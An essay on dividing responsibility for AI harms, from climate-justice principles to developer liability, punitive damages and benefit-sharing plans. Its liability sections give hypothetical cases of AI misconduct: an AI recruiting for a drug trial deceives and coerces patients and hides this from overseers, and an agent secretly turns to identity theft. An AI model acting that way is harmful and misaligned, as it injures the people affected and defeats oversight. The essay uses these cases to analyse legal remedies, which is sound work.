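# Allocating responsibility for AI harms across countries and generations

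## What is being divided, and among whom

Allocating responsibility for AI harms means deciding who must prevent the damage AI causes, who must pay for it and who should be compensated. A few firms in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their models affect people almost everywhere, including children, and will affect people not yet born. Most of the available ideas about how to divide this responsibility come from political philosophers who were writing about climate change.

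Suppose a company in the United States trains a general-purpose language model. A software firm in Singapore adapts it to handle customer calls and sells the service to American banks and retailers. Over ten years, these clients send less and less work to call centres in the Philippines. Some agents lose their jobs, and many school-leavers never get the jobs their older relatives had. This decline is hypothetical, but outsourcing does employ nearly 2 million people in the Philippines and bring in more than 8 per cent of national income, with about 70 per cent of the work coming from North America, according to CNA's June 2026 report *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*. Punongbayan's November 2026 column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* reported that the country's contact centres had added roughly 60,000 workers, though such totals cannot show how many more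 they would have hired without AI.

### Four things called responsibility

Asking who is responsible for the Filipino workers' loss could mean asking who caused it, who is to blame, who is legally liable or who has to put it right. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties that come with a role.

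Causal responsibility is the loosest of these. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the main one. The American developer easily meets this test, since without the model the other conditions (the adaptation, the clients' decision to buy) would not have produced the loss. The Singaporean firm and the clients also meet it, and the Philippine governments whose tax incentives helped build such an exposed industry arguably do too. Even a worker can meet it. MyJoyOnline's *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*, a BBC report republished in August 2026, describes Lisa, a Filipino content writer who edited AI-generated copy for a multinational and then lost her job. She believes she helped train the system that replaced her, but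 nobody would conclude from this that she owes anyone compensation.

On Porter and colleagues' account, an actor who causes harm is to blame only if they could have chosen otherwise, were in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care for others. For example, a bank that switches to a cheaper call service may foresee the layoffs but breach no standard that most people accept.

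Legal liability has its own conditions. In negligence, the usual route to damages in common-law countries, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm within the scope of that duty. A call-centre agent in Manila who lost work to an AI product would very probably fail to show that its developer in California owed them a duty, because firms do not ordinarily owe one to people whose work their products make unnecessary. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can also bear vicarious responsibility for a harm it did not help cause, as an employer may for an employee's wrong. In other cases, only the person most directly involved is held liable. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite what Porter and colleagues call well-documented engineering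 failures. A local firm that adapts a foreign model could easily end up as the only party held liable, since its customers can sue it at home.

The fourth sense is remedial responsibility, a duty to put a bad situation right whether or not one is to blame for it. The political philosopher David Miller, quoted by Thom Brooks, argues that we have to hold somebody responsible for relieving remediable suffering because it is morally intolerable to let it continue. Arguments about diffuse AI harm concern this duty more than the other senses of responsibility. In them, causation and blame serve mainly as rival grounds for assigning the duty to one party rather than another, and legal liability as one way of enforcing it.

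### What there is to do, and who might do it

We also need to specify what the duty requires. Climate policy distinguishes mitigation (cutting or absorbing emissions) from adaptation (helping people cope with the warming that still happens, for instance by building seawalls). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* adds compensation for harm that neither prevents. AI has rough counterparts to all three. A government can prevent harm by restricting or delaying a use of AI, or help people adapt through retraining or benefits that do not depend on having a job. Somebody can also pay workers for the income they lose. Compensation is the weakest of the three where money is a poor substitute for what was lost, as when a people is driven from an ancestral homeland, the encyclopedia's example. Money can more easily replace a wage, but probably not a say in how one's country is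 governed, which matters for harms that concentrate power.

The party that does the work need not be the one that pays for it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a developing country that ought to switch to clean technology while richer countries pay. Similarly, only the Philippine authorities may be able to run a retraining programme in Cebu, but the duty to pay for it may still fall on parties in California or Singapore. Philosophers call a duty to make others do their part a second-order responsibility. The United States government could have a duty to make the developer, which it can tax and regulate, do its part, even if the government itself owed the workers nothing.

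Responsibility could be divided among countries, firms or generations. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, treats which kind of agent should bear the burdens as a separate question from how much each agent owes. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, proposes that an international agreement divide the costs among states and that each state then divide its share among its own citizens. His practical reason is that no agency could enforce individual emission targets for everyone on Earth. He also argues on principle that nations should decide for themselves questions such as whether pensioners get help with higher energy prices.

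In Miller's scheme, dividing the cost among countries leaves open who pays and who is compensated within each one. If negotiators put the cost of the Philippine losses at $10 billion and the American share at $6 billion, the US government could take the $6 billion from the developer, from taxpayers in general, or from lenders. If it borrows, Americans who are now in school will pay part of it. The Philippine government would have to choose how to divide the compensation between the agent who lost a job at forty-five and the eighteen-year-old who never found one. Dividing the cost among firms first does not settle who bears it either. If the developer owes 70 per cent and its software client the rest, the developer's share may fall on shareholders in a dozen countries, and partly on its home treasury if it can deduct the payment from its taxable profits.

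Miller's practical reason for starting with states is also weaker for AI than it was for carbon, because there are few frontier developers and an agreement could name them. This doesn't affect his argument from self-determination.

### Why slow, diffuse harm is the hard case

Some AI harms fit existing institutions fairly well. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts cross-border harms using a grid taken from the political scientist Louis Pauly. One axis is complexity, which is low when the victims and the size of the loss are easy to identify. The other is how long the response has to last.

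| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | A chatbot invents a fact and a customer loses money | A medical chatbot gives bad advice, and known patients fall ill years later |
| **High complexity** | An AI error in nuclear command-and-control starts an escalation | AI systems slowly degrade the information that people everywhere rely on |

The medical example extends the grid, since Tran illustrates that box with nuclear accidents. The chatbot itself comes from Tran, who describes a firm in Southeast Asia building it on an American open model. The law is reasonably clear about the local firm but unsettled about the foreign developer.

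The grid's four boxes differ in who has a reason to act. Insurers already sell or pilot cover for losses from chatbot errors, because they can count the victims and price the damage. For nuclear accidents, governments back the insurers, partly through compensation treaties. A sudden crisis is harder to manage, but it frightens governments into cooperating, as financial crashes have done. The last box has no emergency and often no identifiable victim, and Tran expects states and firms to underinvest in prevention while each waits for others to bear the risk. The grid sorts harms rather than systems because a single model can produce harms in all four boxes.

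The Philippine case belongs mostly in that last category. An individual layoff is easy to see, but ten years of thinner hiring is not, and no part of the system has malfunctioned. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) classes joblessness as a "structural" risk, one that is neither accident nor misuse. It also explains why the market will not correct the problem. A firm loses sales when its product hurts its customers, but it may lose nothing when the product hurts somebody else, and a less careful competitor may reach the market first. On AI's environmental damage, *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes a supply chain so fragmented that each actor can place the worst effects outside its own responsibility. In the Philippine case, the developer can likewise say that it sold a general tool, the Singaporean firm that it served a client, and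 the bank that it changed suppliers.

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) describes the underlying problem. Causes and effects are dispersed, the agents are many and uncoordinated, and institutions are too weak to bind them. Among countries this produces a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. In a hypothetical case, a precaution costs a country $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm, spread evenly over fifty countries. A country that acts alone spends $10 million to save its own people $2 million. If all fifty act, each spends $10 million and its people avoid $100 million of harm. An enforceable treaty would solve this dilemma.

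The problem is worse across generations. If 95 per cent of the harm falls on people who are not yet adults, today's adults in each country pay $10 million and avoid only $5 million of harm themselves, even if all fifty countries comply. Adults who care only about their own generation will reject the treaty, and the people it would protect cannot bargain with them. Gardiner adds that each new generation faces the same incentives once it comes to power.

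### Climate change as the model

Because of these similarities, writers on AI often compare it to climate change. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for bringing more countries into AI governance may be that a regime has to be global to work, an argument familiar from climate and pandemics. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would set each state's obligations by its level of development and its capacity. This follows the environmental law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts. Protection is also uneven, with countries of the Global North averaging 55 on the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) and those of the Global South averaging 27.

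The comparison with climate change is weakest on measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, and scientists can trace the accumulated stock to its sources. Page can therefore report that developed countries produced roughly 75 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions between 1750 and 2005. Even so, states disagree about how to count emissions. Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, recalls the demand that the "survival" emissions of the poor should not count like the "luxury" emissions of the rich. AI harm has no agreed unit. The computing power that went into a model can be measured, but it does not show how much harm the model does, because the same model may tutor a child in one place and put call-centre staff out of work in another.

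The time scales also differ. Gardiner cites an estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years. The losses in the Philippine case unfold over ten years, and most of the firms that caused them will still exist, with many of the same people in charge. That removes some of the difficulty of holding the living responsible for what the dead did, but it also leaves less time to negotiate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought the time scale of superhuman AI was less predictable than that of climate change and possibly much shorter.

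The third difference is that some AI harms are hard to separate from the benefits. Meyer and Sanklecha, in *Climate Justice and Historical Emissions*, describe emissions as a side effect of producing and consuming goods. Nobody wants the carbon dioxide, and a wind turbine can supply the electricity without it. Some AI harms, such as false medical advice, are also unwanted side effects. Lost work is often different, because the worker's lost wage is the saving the client paid for. A policy that prevented all of this loss would also prevent much of the benefit.

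Meyer and Sanklecha also observe that for climate change the main grounds for assigning heavier duties tend to pick out the same countries. The industrialised states emitted more in the past, gained more from it, are less vulnerable and are richer. For AI, these grounds can pick out different parties, so the choice of principle matters more. A rich country may have no frontier developer, and the Singaporean firm may have done much to cause the loss but earned very little from doing so.

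*Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* finds that climate ethicists have largely converged on three principles for dividing the costs, and two other views have developed alongside them. Under the contributor-pays principle, which environmental writers call "polluter pays", parties bear the costs in proportion to how much they contributed to the harm. The beneficiary-pays principle puts the costs on those who gained, even a shareholder or bank customer who did nothing to cause the harm. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth, whatever their connection with the harm. Under the vulnerability principle, duties fall on those whose choices the workers' interests most depend on, and the most exposed get help first. Under the political theorist Iris Marion Young's social connection model, everyone who takes part in an unjust structure, from the developer's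 engineers to the customer who phones the bank, shares a forward-looking duty to change it.

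## The view that those who cause the harm should pay

Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) argues that rich countries should carry most of the cost of climate change, based on the rule parents everywhere teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. Part of the rule's appeal is that people who have to clean up will avoid messes that cost more than they are worth. The rest is that the rule is fair. A factory owner who keeps the profits and leaves the neighbours with the smoke has gained at their expense and without their consent, and treats them as servants by expecting them to deal with it. Shue concludes that the neighbours may demand that the owner take on extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the unfair advantage.

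Shue's principle goes further than the polluter-pays rule that the OECD, a club of rich industrial countries, adopted in 1974. Shue reads that rule as requiring only that prices cover the cost of pollution from now on, while Shue's principle also covers past conduct. *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Neumayer, 2000) gives three arguments for counting past emissions. First, warming depends on gas that has built up over many decades, so counting only current emissions gets the physics wrong. Second, ignoring past emissions would make the victims pay for harm the polluters caused. Third, the planet's capacity to absorb carbon belongs to nobody, so everyone should have an equal share of it, wherever and whenever they live.

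AI does not fill up a shared sink of this kind, so the case for applying the principle to AI has to rest mostly on fairness and incentives. Shue's principle covers costs that one party imposes on others by taking an unfair advantage. Imposing costs without consent is not enough to make an advantage unfair, because ordinary competition does that all the time. A bakery that loses customers to a better one across the street has no claim against it. The call-centre agents in Manila would have to explain why their loss is different, perhaps because it came too fast for anyone to retrain, or because the model learned from their work.

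### Dividing the bill

In its simplest form the principle is a fraction:

share of party *i* = *c*ᵢ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the contribution of party *i*, and the bracket is the sum of all parties' contributions. Before using the formula, the parties have to agree on a unit, a start date, and whether every contribution counts or only the part above a fair share. These choices can affect each party's share more than the facts about who did what. Suppose country A has 100 million people and emitted 60 units of carbon before 1990 and 40 since. Country B has 300 million people and emitted 20 units before 1990 and 80 since.

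| What counts | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| All emissions | 50% | 50% |
| Emissions since 1990 | 33% | 67% |
| All emissions above an equal share per person | 100% | 0% |

The last row follows Neumayer's "historical emission debt". For each year, one takes a country's emissions and subtracts what it would have emitted if everyone on Earth had an equal share:

debt of country *i* = sum over all years of [emissions of *i* − (population of *i* ÷ world population) × world emissions]

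If A and B are the whole world, A's equal share of the 200 units is 50, so A has a debt of 50 and B has a credit of 50. (The example ignores that Neumayer counts only the gas still in the atmosphere.) Defenders of the principle usually want some threshold. Their reasons, according to Blomfield (2023) in *Who is responsible for the climate change problem?*, are that "survival" emissions should not count against the poor and that the atmosphere could have absorbed a limited amount without dangerous warming.

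Nobody has settled these choices for AI. If responsibility were measured by the computing power used in training, the American developer would owe nearly everything for the Philippine losses. If it were measured by revenue from automated calls, the Singaporean firm would owe much more. The start date could be the model's release or the first sale to a call-centre client. A threshold also seems reasonable, since firms have long adopted labour-saving machines and few people think each one creates a debt. It could count only job losses that come faster than workers can retire or retrain, but someone would have to specify that rate.

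### Lobbying, racing and careless release

Blomfield objects that the usual climate formula counts only emissions. A flood does more damage to people who are poor or live behind neglected sea walls, and often somebody wrongfully made them poor or neglected the walls. Whoever did so also contributed to the harm. In Blomfield's example, a flood destroys 60 units of value. Without climate change the loss would have been 10, and without the earlier injustice it would have been 20. Climate change therefore accounts for 50 of the 60 units and the injustice for 40. These add up to 90 because the two causes amplified each other, and no part of the loss is attributable to the emitters alone.

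In *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past*, Caney (2024) also widens the principle to include companies that blocked renewable energy and planners who built cities where people have to drive. Caney would rename it the "contributor to the problem pays" principle.

The nearest match in AI is lobbying against rules. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect a developer that had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. If such a bill became law and a merely careless developer then caused a disaster, the firms that lobbied for the bill would have helped to leave the victims without compensation, even if their own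 models were not involved. But Blomfield counts only unjust contributions, and openly supporting a bill that sets conditions for protection is less clearly unjust than running a misinformation campaign.

Responsibility is harder to assign when developers race each other. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. Weil, an American law professor, thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. Meta would still have contributed to the harm in Caney's sense, but competing is normally allowed, and any wrong lies in what the developers do together. Releasing a model without adequate tests is much easier to judge, because one firm makes the decision and the only dispute is over what counts as adequate.

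These contributions have no common unit. Nobody can say how many months of lobbying equal one rushed release. Blomfield accepts a similar result for climate change and suggests that, given the urgency, it might be more practical to charge the wealthy. The wider version of the principle is probably more accurate about who owes something, but it gives up the fraction that made the narrow version attractive. (Proving that a given firm caused a given loss is a further difficulty, which "superfund" laws on toxic waste partly avoid.)

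### Harm that nobody could foresee

The best-known objection to historical responsibility is that people should not pay for harm they could not have foreseen. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, quotes several versions. Rudolf Schüssler compares charging people for innocent emissions to "clan liability", and Caney, in an earlier work, calls it "extremely harsh". Anyone who accepts the objection needs to choose a date when ignorance stopped being an excuse. Proposed dates range from 1840 to 1995 and include 1896, when the chemist Svante Arrhenius published on carbon dioxide's effect on temperature, and 1990, when the UN's climate panel issued its first report. In the example above, moving the date to 1990 cuts A's share from a half to a third.

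Some philosophers deny that the early emitters were innocent. Butt cites Alexa Zellentin, who argues that industrialists had some indication that they were starting something they could neither predict nor fully control. Shue argues that the objection from ignorance confuses punishment with responsibility. It would be unfair to demand double or triple damages from a mill owner who knew nothing about carbon dioxide, but not to ask for repair of the damage. Neumayer adds that almost no legal system accepts ignorance as an excuse. That seems too strong, since negligence usually requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm.

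Butt replies that ignorance excuses people only if it made a difference. If we are convinced that past emitters would have carried on even with full knowledge, their ignorance does not cancel the duty to remedy the harm. (Whether that duty passes to their descendants is a separate question.) Critics can say that nobody knows what the dead would have done, or that it is odd to hold anyone liable for a hypothetical choice. Butt answers the first objection by requiring a high standard of proof, similar to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial.

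Caney points out that the date also depends on whose knowledge we mean. The general public may have an excuse until 1990, but the president of the American Petroleum Institute quoted a government warning about carbon dioxide to the institute's members in 1965, and ExxonMobil and Total knew of the problem in the 1970s. A company can also outlast the people who ran it, so it can still pay for what it did then.

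### What AI developers and governments had acknowledged

AI developers and governments acknowledged the possibility of catastrophe, lost work and concentrated power at different times and in different detail.

In May 2023, as Weil recalls in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Any of these firms or governments would find it hard to plead ignorance if a later model caused a disaster. Nobody had specified how it would happen, but Butt's test requires only that people had some sense of the likely effects.

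Warnings about job losses came earlier. In a December 2016 report on AI, automation and the economy, the White House said it expected some workers to lose their jobs and the less educated to suffer most. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. In May 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. A developer whose model replaces call-centre staff today therefore cannot credibly claim to be surprised. But, as in the bakery example, people can foresee a loss without having a duty to prevent it.

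There is less evidence that companies and officials foresaw the danger of concentrated power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and warned of a race that would leave too little time for safety. An American executive order of October 2023 addressed the danger that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors. That is a concern about market power, and it is much weaker evidence that officials foresaw that AI might weaken citizens' control over their own governments.

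So the ignorance objection is weaker for AI developers than it was for Victorian mill owners. Butt's hypothetical is hardly needed, because the developers issued the warnings themselves and went on building. The bank that bought a cheaper phone service has a better excuse. But holding firms liable only for risks they have acknowledged would reward those that kept quiet. It would be fairer to judge a firm by what it should have known, given the evidence it had or could reasonably have obtained.

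### Strict liability for developers

Weil turns the contributor-pays principle into a legal rule for AI. Under negligence law, if an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer ran the usual tests and someone then bypassed the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

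Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The law applies it to activities such as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a tiger because they are unusually dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of frontier models in the same way. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions that no regulator has thought of. It may also decide to delay training or releasing a model.

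This approach avoids some of the trouble with units. Weil recommends a tax for carbon because emissions are easy to measure and it is very hard to trace a particular storm to a particular emitter. With AI, Weil expects it to be hard to measure in advance how much risk a firm's decisions add, but easier to trace an accident to the system that caused it.

Draft laws differ in which harms they cover. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly turns to identity theft. The original developer would pay if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model could have foreseen the theft. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability only for catastrophes.

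### When the harm is larger than the firm

Strict liability works only if the firm can pay. Lawyers call a firm that can't "judgment-proof". Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that the developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm to the public is $2 billion, but the developer and its insurers would expect to pay only $40 million. A precaution that costs $300 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion, but would save the developer and its insurers only $20 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

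The $20 billion figure comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), which takes it as roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a bill of that size but many start-ups could not. The data on the start-ups' finances date from mid-2025, and those finances have changed a lot since. A trillion-dollar loss would be fifty times larger and would exceed the net assets that Trout reports for any of the four named companies.

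Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that risk. In one example, a company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a drug trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that sum among the hundred patients, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

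Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm of the ordinary, payable kind, so the first fraction is 1/100 in the drug trial. *E*ₚ measures how closely this sort of injury is linked to the catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all payable injuries. These punitive damages charge the developer for a risk that a reasonable person in its position would have seen, so they are not really punishment in Shue's sense.

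The $2 billion figure is right only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay just $200 million, and the jury would have to award $20 billion to make the developer face the whole risk. The formula allows for this because *C*ₜ is an expected figure, but estimating it from the harm actually done, as Weil suggests, would remove the correction. An award of $20 billion is already the most that the firm and its insurers can pay. According to Weil, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

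Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* answers this worry by putting heavy weight on *E*ₚ, so that the largest awards go to injuries closely tied to the greater danger. The formula then depends most on its least reliable number. Juries would have to estimate both *N* and *E*ₚ for events that have never occurred. Weil replies that any regulator has to guess at the same risks before seeing how the system fails. That is a fair reply about *N*, but a regulator can require a safety test without putting a dollar value on extinction. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the actual loss. The award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the actual loss, so Weil's proposal would probably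 need legislation.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence instead, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer and customers. Weil would subsidize those benefits and still charge for the harm. Ramakrishnan's other objection, which applies to liability in general, seems to me more serious. A firm that expects lawsuits has a reason not to investigate or disclose what its models might do. Society depends on the same firms to discover those risks, so Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts must check their work before anything goes wrong.

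Trout doubts that the ability to pay is the main problem. Making OpenAI or xAI hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, would probably not change how their leaders behave, because the firms are racing for market share and their founders are optimistic. To counter overconfidence, Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money, could not release the model. Another proposal in Lawfare would make the other frontier firms share the part of a catastrophe's cost that the responsible firm cannot pay. That fits the contributor-pays principle only if the other firms contributed to the catastrophe, for instance by racing.

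Even if all of this worked, it would serve the incentive part of Shue's argument much better than the fairness part. The $2 billion goes to a hundred patients, and nothing is set aside for the victims of a later catastrophe. Foreign victims may also struggle to collect from a developer with no assets in their country, so Weil wants treaties under which states enforce each other's judgments. Weil also accepts that tort law cannot handle election interference or harms that result from long chains of causes. Strict liability would not help the call-centre agents in Manila either, because a court would still see no wrong to compensate.

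## The view that those who profit should pay

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gained from a harmful activity should pay for the harm, even if they did nothing wrong. This means someone can still be asked to pay when those who caused the harm did not know about it or have died. Nearly all the early emitters of greenhouse gases are dead, but their gains survive in railways, universities and family fortunes, and the people who now enjoy those gains are able to pay.

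Axel Gosseries's *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004) defends the principle by comparing people in rich countries to free-riders, who enjoy something while others bear the burden. An American who benefits from nineteenth-century coal and leaves Bangladeshis to cope with the floods is free-riding, even if the people who burned the coal were blameless. Page's *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012) argues that the benefits and burdens of industrialisation have the same origin, so states that hold the benefits should give up some of them to meet the burdens.

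In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Butt argues that if we sincerely condemn an injustice somebody else committed, we cannot be content to keep what it brought us while its victims go without. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), Robert Goodin and Christian Barry consider people who profited from a wrong without helping with it or conniving at it. If the profit is a stolen painting, they can give it back. It is harder to know what they owe when the gain is a higher share price or a cheaper service, which nobody took from the victim.

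Butt, Goodin and Barry therefore require an injustice before those who profit must pay, while Gosseries and Page do not. If it is not unjust for the call-centre agents in Manila to lose work to a cheaper service, Butt's argument gives them no claim on the American banks. The free-riding argument might give them a claim, but it might also give one to the bakery that lost its customers to a better bakery.

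### Innocent and unwilling beneficiaries

Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio gains $300 from the switch to automated calls because the teacher's pension fund owns shares in one of the banks. The teacher did nothing wrong and had never heard of the switch. The law sometimes requires innocent recipients to give money back. Someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake, for example, normally has to repay it, although English law protects a recipient who has already spent the money in good faith. A similar limit seems reasonable here. The teacher's innocence is a good reason to ask for no more than the $300, but a weaker reason to ask for nothing.

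Some people could not have refused the benefit they received. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it. He thought a resident who had enjoyed the broadcasts did not owe the neighbours a day's work. Likewise, a child born in an industrial country cannot decline the roads and hospitals that coal helped to build. Defenders of the principle can reply that people may still be able to give up a benefit they could not refuse. That is a good answer for inherited money, but not for a healthy childhood, which nobody can return.

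The beneficiary-pays principle can only be part of an answer, because some harms benefit nobody. A developer might release a badly tested medical chatbot, lose money on it and close, leaving hundreds of patients worse off. Under the principle, nobody would owe those patients compensation.

### Giving up a gain and making good a loss

What people gained from an activity and what others lost from it are usually different sums. Suppose American clients used to pay a Manila call centre $100 million a year, of which $60 million went to wages. They now pay the Singaporean firm $55 million for an automated service. After costs, that firm keeps $2 million and the American developer keeps $3 million. The clients save $45 million, so the total gain is $50 million a year. (The example ignores the call-centre company's own lost profit.)

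| What happens | Total gain | Workers' loss | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents find other work paying $25 million | $50m | $35m | $35m |
| Agents find no other work | $50m | $60m | $50m |
| The service disappoints, and clients and both firms only break even | $0 | $60m | $0 |

If the gainers have to compensate the workers, they pay the amount in the "Workers' loss" column. If they have to give up what they gained, they pay the amount under "Total gain". When the workers find other jobs, the total gain exceeds their loss by $15 million, and somebody has to decide where the surplus goes. When they find none, the gain falls $10 million short of their loss. A cautious version of the principle would charge the smaller of the two amounts, so that nobody pays more than they gained and no worker receives more than they lost.

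The principle would also make the clients pay most, because they made 90 per cent of the gain, while the developer made 6 per cent and the Singaporean firm 4 per cent. If responsibility were measured by computing power, the developer would owe nearly everything. Competition may also force the banks to pass their savings on to millions of customers through slightly lower fees, which would make those customers the real beneficiaries.

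All these figures depend on what would have happened without automation. If the clients would have moved their calls to a cheaper human call centre that charged $80 million, automation saved them only $25 million, and the agents in Manila would have lost the work anyway.

### A claim to share in the benefits

People can also have a claim on somebody's gains without having lost anything. In the seventeenth century the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and hid them from rivals for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. The Chamberlens did not injure those families, but it is hard to believe that they owed them nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, begin with this case. They argue that everyone on Earth is entitled to benefit materially from advanced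 technologies, including AI. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind.)

They give five arguments. Three of them do not depend on who helped to make the technology or on whether the rules of the world economy are just:

- **Human rights.** People have a right to basic goods such as health care and schooling, and so to a technology that is necessary, or the best feasible means, for providing them. This claim runs out once everyone has the basics.
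- **Beneficence.** Developers who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves should do it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh measure the cost against the good it does, so even an expensive model can be cheap to share. Some philosophers reply that the absolute size of the sacrifice matters too.
- **Circumstances of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. That is unfair, and wider access to technology could make life chances less unequal.

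These arguments mostly assign the duty to states, the fortunate or whoever is able to help. Under them, a developer's profits matter mainly because they make the developer more able to help. The other two arguments explain more fully why those who gain should pay.

The "global tree of knowledge" argument is that every invention draws on ideas built up over millennia, and on the work of teachers, miners and taxpayers alive today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that Nozick's resident enjoys the broadcasts passively, but argue that AI developers use public knowledge on an industrial scale to build commercial products, and so owe something back. It is less clear that they owe it to everyone, since a subsistence fisher or a small child may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can sort out who contributed what, so in practice it is best to make sure everyone benefits.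 That answer would be weaker if someone found a reliable way to trace whose work a model had learned from.

The argument from global economic institutions is closer to Butt's. The rules of world trade and finance are unjust to many poor countries, and those who benefit from them, including technology companies, may have a special reason to help remedy the injustice.

A claim to share benefits differs from a claim to compensation, even when the same company owes both. A nurse in Manila whose job AI has not affected has as good a claim to share as the dismissed call-centre agent. Free access to a useful model might satisfy that claim, but it would not replace the agent's wage. Dividing the $50 million gain among the roughly 115 million people in the Philippines would give each person about 43 cents. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a further argument, compensation for the risks that technology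 imposes, but do not develop it. They do not specify an amount, and they accept that inventors may deserve more than other people.

### Plans to distribute AI's gains

Most of the actual plans are about sharing benefits. An early one, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have developers promise to share part of any enormous future profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, discusses a global fund. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate, and Anthropic published an economic policy framework.

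| Plan | Trigger | Rate | Who pays | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profits above 0.1% of world output | 1%, rising to 50% | Developers that signed | People worldwide |
| Global fund | None set | None set | Developers and the states that host them | Poorer countries |
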